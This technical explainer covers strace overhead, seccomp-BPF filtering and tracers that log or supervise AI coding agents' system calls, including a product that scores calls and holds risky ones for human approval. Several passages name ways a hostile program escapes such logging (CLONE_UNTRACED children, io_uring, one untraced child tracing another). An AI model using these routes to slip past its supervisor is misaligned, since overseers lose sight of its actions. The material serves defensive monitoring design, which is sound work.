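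Newer timings of strace on compilers, package installs or test runners are hard to find. The ptrace figures in *SysComb* (2026) come from one call repeated in a loop. Houssel and colleagues (2026) timed only eBPF programs, and they measured processor time rather than elapsed time. Their workloads were 50,000 web requests, 50,000 file writes and 50,000 runs of `echo` on a 24-core machine. A developer who needs a precise figure for current hardware therefore has to time their own build.

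### Which test suites suffer most

A test suite can behave like BLAST or like a loop of tiny programs, depending on how its authors wrote it. Git's suite is an extreme case of the second kind. Its tests are shell scripts that run git over and over and check the results with standard utilities. In October 2016, when Git's developers were discussing why the suite had become so slow, King (2016), in *Drastic jump in the time required for the test suite*, published counts from an strace log of a full run:

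| Program | Times started |
|---|---|
| `git` | 152,271 |
| Wrapper script for `git` | 57,340 |
| `sed` | 16,865 |
| `rm` | 12,650 |
| `cat` | 11,257 |
| `git-sh-i18n--envsubst`, a helper for translated messages | 9,326 |
| `diff` | 9,079 |
| `wc` | 8,013 |
| `mv` | 5,924 |
| `grep` | 4,566 |

These ten programs account for about 287,000 starts. The list leaves out subshells, which the shell forks without calling exec. King thought there were many of them, and wrote a script to count them by rebuilding the process tree from the log.

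King didn't publish times for the suite with and without strace, but we can estimate the overhead from the time strace takes per system call. If each start takes 50 system calls, the 287,000 starts make about 14 million. At 10 microseconds per call, strace needs nearly two and a half minutes to handle them, and at the 19 microseconds of the patched Intel machine, about four and a half. Running the tests in parallel doesn't shorten this, because one strace still handles every stop. The actual overhead would be higher, because git also makes system calls after it has loaded.

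By contrast, a numerical library's test suite might run for five minutes in a single process and make 200,000 system calls. Under the same assumptions, strace adds two seconds. Both suites may print similar lists of passes and failures, so the agent can't tell from the output which one tracing will slow more.

Several other habits of test authors make a suite expensive to trace:

- Some suites create a fresh directory of files for each test and delete it afterwards. Postmark and `cp`, the benchmarks closest to this, had factors of 7.50 and 4.80.
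- Integration tests often send many small requests to a server on the same machine. HTTP servers under load had a factor of 5.14.
- Some runners start a new interpreter for each test file, which then loads the same modules again. Python's data science benchmarks, some of which do little but import modules, had a factor of 1.84.

A suite can combine all three. Many test suites for web services start the server, fill a temporary database and send the server requests, repeating these steps for each test.

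### How a slow test becomes a failed test

A slower test still passes unless something depends on time. The simplest case is a time limit in the test runner. By default, Mocha fails a JavaScript test after two seconds and Jest after five, while `go test` stops a package's test program after ten minutes. With a five-second limit, a test that normally takes two seconds fails if strace slows it by a factor of more than 2.5. Judging by the figures from Grayson and colleagues, a test that checks out a repository or compiles a small program could slow down by more than that.

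Fixed waits are less visible, because the test doesn't report a timeout. Suppose that a script tests the service whose port the agent has just changed:

```
./server &
sleep 1
curl --fail http://localhost:9090/health
```

The server takes 0.4 seconds to load its libraries, read its configuration and open the port without strace, and 1.2 seconds with a slowdown factor of 3. `sleep` still takes one second because strace doesn't affect the clock, so `curl` runs before the server is listening and fails to connect. A model that has just edited the port number would naturally attribute the failure to that edit. A script that retries the connection every 100 milliseconds until it succeeds avoids this problem.

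Tracing can also change the order in which things happen. Witzke, Lößer and colleagues (2024), in *Low-level I/O Monitoring for Scientific Workflows*, describe monitoring with ptrace as blocking, but it blocks only the thread that makes the system call. Suppose that a test starts a worker thread to write a file, computes something for 20 milliseconds and then reads the file:

1. Without strace, the worker finishes in 5 milliseconds, and the test passes.
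2. Under strace, the worker needs 25 milliseconds for the same calls.
3. The main thread makes no calls while it computes, so it still takes 20 milliseconds.
4. It reads the file before the worker has finished writing, and the test fails.

The test already had a race, and a busy machine could have triggered it without strace. Strace can also hide a bug that appears only when two threads reach the same point within a few microseconds of each other, because its stops may keep the threads apart. A test that sometimes fails would then pass every time under strace.

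Tests that compare two durations are fragile for the same reason as the benchmarks in the previous section. For example, a test may require that reading a value from a cache takes less than half as long as recomputing it. If the cache is on disk, strace slows the read but not the computation.

When a test fails because strace slowed it down, the model may raise a time limit in the project's configuration, add a longer `sleep`, or rewrite code that was correct, and those edits stay in the project after tracing ends. A wrapper can reduce this risk by setting a longer limit for traced runs if the test runner accepts one from outside the project, as `go test` does with `-timeout`. If a test still fails with a timeout or a refused connection, the application can rerun it without strace, as it would after a `sudo` failure, before passing the result to the model.

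A command that exceeds the agent's own time limit doesn't always fail. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* that Codex waits about one second by default, then lets the command continue in the background and checks on it with further tool calls. The earlier version that OpenOxide examined stopped the command after ten seconds. With the newer behaviour, a command that strace pushes past one second requires at least one more tool call, but the model still gets the real result.

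### Which agent commands would slow down

Zhu and colleagues work at the University of Washington, and their TraceLab data show which programs coding agents actually run. Besides making up 56.9% of tool calls, Bash commands take up 56.6% of the total time spent in tools. The researchers parsed 158,610 Bash commands from Claude and 264,670 from Codex and split each one into the programs it names:

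| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that name several programs | 84.2% | 28.7% |
| Average programs per command | 5.62 | 1.53 |
| Git's share of program runs | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Python's share of program runs | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Python's share of execution time | More than half | 35.7% |

These averages understate the number of processes a tracer records, because they are counted from the text of the commands. The example command names three programs but creates ten processes. The difference is small for short utilities, which rarely start other programs. Of such utilities, Claude often uses `grep`, `head` and `tail`, while Codex tends to use `sed` and `rg`, a fast search program.

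An average Claude command would therefore hardly slow down. If each of its 5.62 programs makes 50 to 100 system calls, the stops add 3 to 6 milliseconds at 10 microseconds per call. The exceptions are commands that touch many files, start many programs or install software. The estimates below are inferences from the cost model and from the results of Grayson and colleagues, not measurements of agents:

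| Command | Basis for the estimate | Likely effect of strace |
|---|---|---|
| `ls`, `head`, `tail` or `sed` on one file | A few hundred system calls | A few milliseconds |
| `git status` with 20,000 tracked files | At least one call per file | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
| `grep -r` over 20,000 files | About six calls per file | 1 to 2.5 seconds |
| `git checkout` that rewrites many files | Checkouts: 2.60 | Two to three times as long |
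| `make` on a C project | Builds: 2.0 to 3.1 | Two to three times as long |
| Package install with `pip`, `uv` or `conda` | Unpacking archives: 2.14; small files: 7.50 | At least twice as long, apart from downloads |
| Python script that mostly computes | Numerical programs: 1.16 | Barely noticeable |
| Python script that mostly imports modules and reads files | Data science in Python: 1.84 | Up to twice as long |

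`rg` may lose more than `grep`, because its search threads all have to queue for strace.

Python matters most for the total because it takes up more than half of Claude's observed execution time. That share covers only commands that run a single program, which make up less than a sixth of Claude's total. Zhu and colleagues couldn't divide the time of a longer command among its parts. The effect of strace on a session also depends on what the Python scripts were doing, which the share doesn't show. Tracing would add little if they mostly trained models or crunched numbers, but it could add a great deal if they mostly ran test suites that start other programs. `python`, `uv` and `conda` also had the most variable run times, with some runs lasting several minutes, so doubling one of those would delay the agent more than tracing thousands of `grep` calls.

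Developers can replace these guesses by counting the system calls their own commands make. *What strace -c taught me about a fast CLI* reports 664,447 system calls in one run of a command-line tool. At 10 to 20 microseconds per call, that run would spend 7 to 13 seconds in stops, long enough for a user to notice.

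## Using seccomp to stop only at chosen calls

An effect log doesn't need most of those stops. It needs only a few dozen kinds of call, and `read`, `write`, `fstat` and `close`, which make up much of a typical trace, are not among them. With a seccomp filter, the kernel checks each call itself and stops the thread only if the call is on a list. strace has supported this since version 5.3 (2019) through the `--seccomp-bpf` option.

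### What a filter does

Seccomp, short for secure computing, restricts the system calls a process can make. Will Drewry added filters to it in Linux 3.5, and Chrome uses them in its sandbox. A filter is a short program that a process installs in itself. It is written in the older, simpler form of BPF, which the network tool tcpdump also uses to pick out packets, not the eBPF of tools such as bpftrace.

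The kernel runs the filter before every system call that the process makes. The filter can read the call's number, a code for the set of call numbers in use, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the values of up to six arguments. It returns a number that tells the kernel what to do. The Linux manual's *seccomp(2)* lists eight possible actions, and strace's filter uses two of them:

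- SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW: the kernel carries out the call as usual.
- SECCOMP_RET_TRACE: the kernel stops the thread and reports an event stop to its tracer, provided that the tracer has set the option PTRACE_O_TRACESECCOMP.

SECCOMP_RET_TRACE was originally used for sandboxing. A filter can't read a file name, because the name is in the program's memory, so a sandbox could use this action to pass the call to a helper process that can read the name. strace uses the same action for logging. Its filter returns SECCOMP_RET_TRACE for the calls the user selected with `-e trace=` and SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW for the rest.

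### From one match to the next

When strace starts the example command, its child installs the filter in itself and then execs `bash`. Processes inherit filters from their parents and keep them across an exec, so `sed` runs under the same filter:

1. `sed` reads `config.ini`. The filter returns SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW for `read`, and `sed` gets its data without a stop.
2. `sed` calls `rename`. The filter returns SECCOMP_RET_TRACE, and the kernel stops the thread before renaming anything.
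3. `waitpid` reports a seccomp event to strace. strace copies the two file names and prints the start of the line, as it would at an entry stop.
4. strace restarts `sed` with PTRACE_SYSCALL. The kernel performs the rename and stops the thread again at the exit stop, where strace reads the result.
5. strace restarts `sed` with PTRACE_CONT, which lets a thread run without stopping at system calls. Its next syscall-related stop comes when the filter matches another call.

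Step 4 needs PTRACE_SYSCALL because the kernel runs filters only before a call, so a filter can't trigger a stop when the call returns. With PTRACE_CONT, the log would include the rename but not whether it succeeded.

Some stops fall in the middle of a call. When bash calls `clone`, for example, the fork event comes after the seccomp event and before the exit stop. In the source code of strace 5.16, Chen and Chaignon, in *filter seccomp*, cover these cases with one rule:

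```
if the thread is inside a call on the list:
    restart it with PTRACE_SYSCALL
else:
    restart it with PTRACE_CONT
```

Fork, exec and signal stops still occur with the filter on, and the tracer still receives exit reports. The effect log therefore keeps its `+++ exited` lines even though the exit calls aren't on its list.

### The change in Linux 4.8

On kernels before 4.8, the seccomp event came before the entry stop. If the tracer then restarted the thread with PTRACE_SYSCALL, the thread stopped at the entry to the same call, and a second PTRACE_SYSCALL took it to the exit stop. Each call on the list therefore caused three stops. Since Linux 4.8, the event comes after the point where the entry stop would be, so PTRACE_SYSCALL leads straight to the exit stop, and each call on the list causes only two.

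A tracer that assumes the wrong order of stops will mistake an exit stop for an entry stop. strace tests the order each time it starts with the option. It forks a child with a filter that matches only `gettid`, has the child call `gettid`, and checks which stop arrives first.

The change in Linux 4.8 also closed a security hole. A tracer can replace a call's number while the thread is stopped at the seccomp event. Before 4.8, the kernel didn't run the filters again afterwards, so a tracer could turn a permitted call into a forbidden one. Docker blocks `ptrace` on older kernels for this reason. The kernel now runs all the filters again after the event, and on this second run it treats `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` as permission to make the call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* still describes the old behaviour, so developers who write their own tracer should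 follow *ptrace(2)* on this point.

### Two ways to match a call number

Seccomp filters use a form of BPF that has no lookup tables, so strace has to turn the user's list of system calls into a series of comparisons. It has two methods for this.

The linear method compares the call's number with each entry on the list, but consecutive numbers share one range check. On 64-bit Intel and AMD machines, for example, the nine calls from `chdir` to `symlink` have the numbers 80 to 88 and all belong in an effect log, so two instructions cover all nine.

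The bit-array method divides the call numbers into groups of 32 and stores each group as a 32-bit number, with one bit per call. For `rename`, number 82, the filter works as follows:

1. It divides 82 by 32, which gives group 2 with a remainder of 18.
2. It compares the group number with 0, 1 and 2 in turn until it finds a match.
3. It tests bit 18 of that group's number. If the bit is 1, it returns SECCOMP_RET_TRACE.

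Bit arrays produce a shorter filter when the list has many scattered calls, because each group takes at most three instructions however many of its calls are on the list. The linear method produces a shorter one when the list is short or has long runs of consecutive call numbers. The effect log's list takes about 30 comparison instructions with the linear method and about 40 with bit arrays, counting only the 64-bit calls. strace builds both versions and installs the shorter one.

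On an Intel or AMD machine, the filter has a separate list for each set of call numbers the kernel accepts. It checks the code for the set before the number, so it correctly handles both 32-bit programs and 64-bit programs that use the old `int 0x80` route. The filter also stops the thread if a number is beyond the end of strace's own table, as may happen with calls added in a new kernel. But strace then restarts the thread with PTRACE_CONT, so it doesn't get the call's result.

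Some older 32-bit programs make network calls through `socketcall`, a single system call whose first argument selects the operation. In his 2020 slides, Chaignon listed these operations as unsupported because strace's filter didn't examine arguments. The 5.16 code always stops at `socketcall`, and strace filters the calls afterwards, so `connect` should still reach the effect log for these programs, but they should also stop at each of their other network calls.

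### What the filter saves

The cost model needs two changes. Only calls on the list cause stops, and the kernel spends a little time running the filter on every call:

```
added time = 2 × K × s  +  N × c  +  K × d  +  P × f
```

K is the number of calls on the list, c is the time to run the filter once, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Suppose that 100,000 of the example's 2,000,000 calls are on the list. That is twice as many as strace printed in the earlier example, because the list includes every open and most opens in a build are read-only. With the same assumed 5 microseconds per stop, and an assumed 0.1 microseconds for the filter, the model gives:

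| | Plain strace | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 20 s | 1 s |
| Running the filter | None | 0.2 s |
| Printing 100,000 calls | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Attaching to 1,000 processes | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Total | 20.35 s | 1.55 s |

On a kernel before 4.8, the stops would take 1.5 seconds because each listed call causes three.

The figure for the filter is a guess, but measurements from another project also suggest that filters add little time. gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, uses seccomp to restrict its own system calls. By comparing runs with its normal filters and with an empty one, gVisor (2024) estimated that better filters could save at most 3.4 seconds of a build of Abseil, a C++ library. Its filters and the calls they check differ from strace's, so the result doesn't give a value for c. Linux 5.11 and later can also work out in advance which call numbers a simple filter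 always allows, and skip the filter for those calls.

A developer can measure the filter's cost with the `dd` test:

```
strace -f --seccomp-bpf -e trace=accept \
  dd if=/dev/zero of=/dev/null bs=1 count=500k
```

Nearly all of the 1,024,000 calls now pass through the filter without a stop. Dividing the extra time over an untraced run by the number of calls gives c.

The filter also shortens the queue of calls waiting for strace. If only one call in twenty is on the filter's list, the command tree can make about two million calls per second before strace becomes the bottleneck, instead of 100,000. The eight compilers in the earlier example would then send strace only 8,000 calls per second.

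How much a command gains depends on its share of listed calls. These estimates cover only the stops, at 10 to 20 microseconds per call:

| Command | Calls that still stop | Plain strace | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status`, 20,000 files in 2,000 directories | One open per directory | 0.2 to 0.5 s | 0.02 to 0.04 s |
| `grep -r` over 20,000 files | One open per file, of about six calls | 1 to 2.5 s | 0.2 to 0.4 s |
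| Git's test suite, 287,000 program starts | About 10 of 50 calls per start | 2.5 to 4.5 min | 0.5 to 1 min |

Test suites that start many small programs gain less from seccomp filtering than searches do, because an effect log must record several calls to start each program and more when the program opens its libraries.

#### A kernel build with the filter

Chaignon tested `--seccomp-bpf` on a Linux kernel build, tracing only `connect`. *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf* reports that the build ran about twice as fast as under plain strace and only slightly slower than without tracing. This fits his later slides, where plain strace doubled the build time. He gave no exact time for the run with the filter and warned that the gain depends on the machine and the workload. He expected larger gains elsewhere because disk writes limited his own build.

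An effect log would gain less from the filter on the same build, because it also stops the compilers at each header file they open. With only `connect` on the list, the filter removed almost every stop. More recent build timings with the option are hard to find, and no published figure seems to cover a list as long as the effect log's.

In 2019 Chaignon wrote that strace's developers might turn the seccomp filter on by default if the experiment succeeded. The May 2026 manual still describes it as an option and recommends it as the way to reduce tracing overhead.

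### Limits of the option

Adding `--seccomp-bpf` to the command line for the effect log is enough to use the filter, but *strace(1)* lists several restrictions:

| Restriction | Consequence for an agent's wrapper |
|---|---|
| The option has no effect without `-f` | The wrapper must pass both. In the first versions, the option turned on `-f` by itself |
| It doesn't work with `-p` | strace can't filter a server or agent that is already running, because Linux has no way to add a filter to another process |
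| It doesn't work with `--syscall-limit` or `--detach-on` | The wrapper needs another way to limit the log of a command that never ends |
| It turns on `--kill-on-exit` | If strace dies, so does everything it was tracing, including a development server |
| Setting up the filter can fail | strace then stops at every call, as if the option were absent |

The setup fails if the list produces too long a filter, if seccomp isn't available, or if another process is tracing strace. The command still runs, but more slowly, and its exit status doesn't change, so the application may not detect the failure. However, strace 5.16 prints "seccomp filter is requested but unavailable" on standard error, even if `-o` sends the trace to a file. An agent's shell tool would pass that line to the model as part of the command's output.

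To avoid this, a wrapper can first test the option by running `true` under strace with the full set of options. If strace prints anything on standard error, the wrapper should leave the option out and accept the slower trace.

The filter also interferes with `sudo`. An ordinary Linux process must set a flag called no_new_privs before it can install a filter. The flag stops the process and its descendants from gaining privileges through set-user-ID programs such as `sudo`. Without this rule, a user could start a privileged program under a filter that makes its security calls appear to succeed. In the code by Chen and Chaignon, strace sets the flag whenever it installs a filter, even when running as root. The usual way to make `sudo` work in a trace, running strace as root with `-u`, therefore fails with `--seccomp-bpf`. A wrapper has to trace commands that use `sudo` without the filter.

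### A filtered process without a tracer

A process can't remove its seccomp filter, so the filter stays in place if the tracer goes away. If the filter then returns SECCOMP_RET_TRACE, the kernel has no tracer to notify, so it skips the call and returns the error ENOSYS, "Function not implemented".

If strace crashed and left the agent's web server running, the server could still answer requests on connections it already had, because `read` and `write` aren't on the list. It could not open a file, start a program or delete anything. Its error messages would suggest that the kernel had no `openat` call, and a model that read them would be unlikely to find the cause. `--kill-on-exit` prevents this by killing the server when strace exits.

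A child created with the CLONE_UNTRACED flag inherits the filter but never has a tracer, and strace can't kill it on exit. *strace(1)* lists this as a bug. The inherited filter is still useful for an effect log, because a program that uses the flag to escape the log gets a child that can't make any of the listed calls. Under plain strace, the child could change files unobserved.

This protection is incomplete. The child can still write to files that its parent had already opened, and it can use io_uring, whose file operations don't pass through seccomp. A hostile program could also create two untraced children and have one trace the other, which would let the listed calls through again. Adding `io_uring_setup` to the list at least logs that a program used io_uring.

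### When another filter hides a call

A thread can have several filters, for example one from Docker, one from the agent's sandbox and one from strace. The kernel runs all of them for each call, starting with the newest, and follows the action with the highest precedence. From highest to lowest, the order is:

1. Kill the process
2. Kill the thread
3. Send the thread a signal (SECCOMP_RET_TRAP)
4. Return an error (SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO)
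5. Notify a supervisor (SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF)
6. Notify the tracer (SECCOMP_RET_TRACE)
7. Log the call and carry it out
8. Carry it out

If another filter returns an action that takes precedence over `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` for a call, strace receives no seccomp event for that call. Suppose a sandbox's filter returns an error for `connect`, and a package's install script tries to send data to an outside server. Plain strace would record the `connect` call and its error, but strace using its own filter would not record the call.

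Leaving a blocked call out of a list of changes does no harm, since the call had no effect, but a reviewer looking for suspicious behaviour would want to see the attempt. Blocked file operations usually remain visible, because the kernel refuses most of them based on file permissions, after the filters have run.

Container managers act as supervisors, using seccomp notifications to carry out certain operations, such as `mount`, on a container's behalf. The mount succeeds, but the manager performs it, so it wouldn't appear in a log of the command's own calls.

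### Skipping read-only opens

strace selects calls only by name, so every `openat` causes two stops even with the filter, although the effect log then discards most of them. A developer who writes a tracer for effect logs can also filter on the arguments.

The third argument of `openat` is a set of flags, which the program passes in a register. The filter can read that value directly. A filter for 64-bit Intel and AMD machines might look like this:

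```
        ld  [4]                    /* set of call numbers */
        jne #0xc000003e, trace     /* not the 64-bit set */
        ld  [0]                    /* call number */
        jge #0x40000000, trace     /* x32 variant of a call */
        jeq #82, trace             /* rename */
        jeq #437, trace            /* openat2 */
        jeq #257, flags            /* openat */
        ...                        /* the rest of the list */
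        ja  allow
flags:  ld  [32]                   /* third argument */
        jset #0x243, trace, allow  /* any flag that allows changes? */
allow:  ret #0x7fff0000            /* SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW */
trace:  ret #0x7ff00000            /* SECCOMP_RET_TRACE */
```

The number 0x243 combines O_WRONLY, O_RDWR, O_CREAT and O_TRUNC. If none of these flags is set, the program can't change the file through this call, and the kernel opens the file without stopping the program. The older `open` call needs the same test on its second argument.

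The first two tests matter for correctness. This filter stops at every call of a 32-bit program and lets the tracer decode it. x32 is a rarely used variant for 64-bit processors that shares the architecture code of the ordinary 64-bit set but adds a high bit to each system call number. Without the test for that bit, a program on a kernel with x32 support could call `rename` under its x32 number and the filter would miss it.

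The same test doesn't work for `openat2`, a newer call, because its flags are in a structure passed by pointer, and a filter can't follow pointers. The tracer has to stop the process at each `openat2` call and read the structure itself. Most programs still use `openat`, so this adds little overhead for now.

If 80,000 of the 100,000 listed calls in the cost model were read-only opens, skipping them would cut the stops from 1 second to 0.2 seconds. The log would also lose information:

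- Reads of sensitive files such as `~/.npmrc` would no longer appear. The filter can't make an exception for them, because it can't read the path.
- Directories opened for reading would be missing too, so a line like `unlinkat(4, "a.o", 0)` would have no matching open. The tracer can instead ask the kernel which directory descriptor 4 refers to while the thread is stopped, as strace's `-y` does.

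### Other uses of a purpose-built tracer

A purpose-built tracer can avoid more stops. It doesn't have to stop at `clone` or `vfork`, because the fork, vfork and clone events already supply the new process's ID. It can also skip `chdir` if it looks up the thread's current directory at each stop. After the seccomp event for an `execve`, it can restart the thread with PTRACE_CONT and avoid the exit stop, because only a successful exec produces an exec event.

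A tracer can save a file before the program alters it, so that the change can be undone. When `tee` enters its `openat` call for `test.log`, the kernel stops the thread while the old contents are still on disk. The tracer can copy the file and then let the call continue. For the `rename` that replaces `config.ini`, the tracer can create a hard link, a second name for the old file, which takes almost no time. A hard link wouldn't protect `test.log`, because truncating a file empties it under all of its names.

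strace has no such feature, so an application that relies on it must copy files before the command starts, when it doesn't yet know which ones will change. Copies at the stop have their own costs. The tracer can't attend to other threads while it copies a large file, unless it passes that job to a helper. A hostile program can still switch the file name after the tracer has read it, in which case the tracer saves the wrong file.

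### grith's supervisor

A tracer can also block a call by setting its number to -1 and choosing the value the program gets back. grith's *Supervising AI agents with seccomp-BPF and ptrace* (2026) describes a product that does this for coding agents. The product starts the agent under a seccomp filter that stops only at calls for file access, network connections, new processes and similar operations. All other calls, such as `read`, run at full speed. The filter and the tracing extend to every program the agent starts.

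At each stop, grith's supervisor scores the call's risk using 18 checks in three phases. The early checks compare paths and programs with fixed lists. Later ones search for secrets and destructive commands, or consider the agent's earlier actions. The scoring uses no language model. The supervisor allows calls that score below 3.0 and returns a permission error to the program for those that score above 8.0. It holds calls with scores in between until a person decides, for up to 300 seconds by default.

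grith gives two performance targets. At least 95% of intercepted calls should cost less than 50 microseconds each, and the agent's work as a whole should take less than 5% longer. The company doesn't say that it has met either. The only measurements it reports are for the scoring: a median of 20 microseconds per call, and 1 to 3 milliseconds for the pattern search when it runs. The first target therefore allows the pattern search on at most one call in twenty.

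The two targets may also conflict on builds. At 50 microseconds per call, a program that makes 1,000 intercepted calls per second slows down by 5%. A compiler that opens 300 header files in a fifth of a second makes 1,500 opens per second, which slows it down by 7.5%. The build would stay within the slowdown target if each call took much less than the limit, but confirming this would require timing real builds. An effect log doesn't need to score calls or hold them for approval, so a tracer that only logs should be faster than this design.

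### User notification

Linux 5.0 added a way to pass chosen calls to another process without ptrace. A filter can return SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF, which pauses the calling thread and sends a message to a supervisor process. The supervisor replies with a return value or an error, or tells the kernel to carry out the call.

| | Seccomp with ptrace | User notification |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses per listed call | Two | One |
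| Result of a call that the kernel carries out | Available at the exit stop | Not available |
| Reports of forks, successful execs and exits | Event stops and `waitpid` | None |
| gdb and LeakSanitizer inside the command | Fail | Work |
| Spreading the work over several threads | Difficult | Possible, because several threads can read messages from one filter |
| If the tracer or supervisor is gone | Listed calls fail with ENOSYS | Listed calls fail with ENOSYS |

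The supervisor can get a call's result only by performing the operation itself. For an `openat`, it copies the file name into its own memory, opens the file and installs the new descriptor in the waiting process. Because it logs and opens the same copy of the name, another thread can't make the log wrong by changing the name in between. But the supervisor has to reproduce the program's current directory, permissions and view of the file system for each call, and a mistake would change how the program behaves.

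A thread can have only one filter of this kind, so the method fails in a container whose manager already uses one. A signal can also interrupt the waiting thread and cancel its message. The Linux kernel documentation describes flags that delay or restart the thread's call, but warns that repeated signals can then hold up a message indefinitely.
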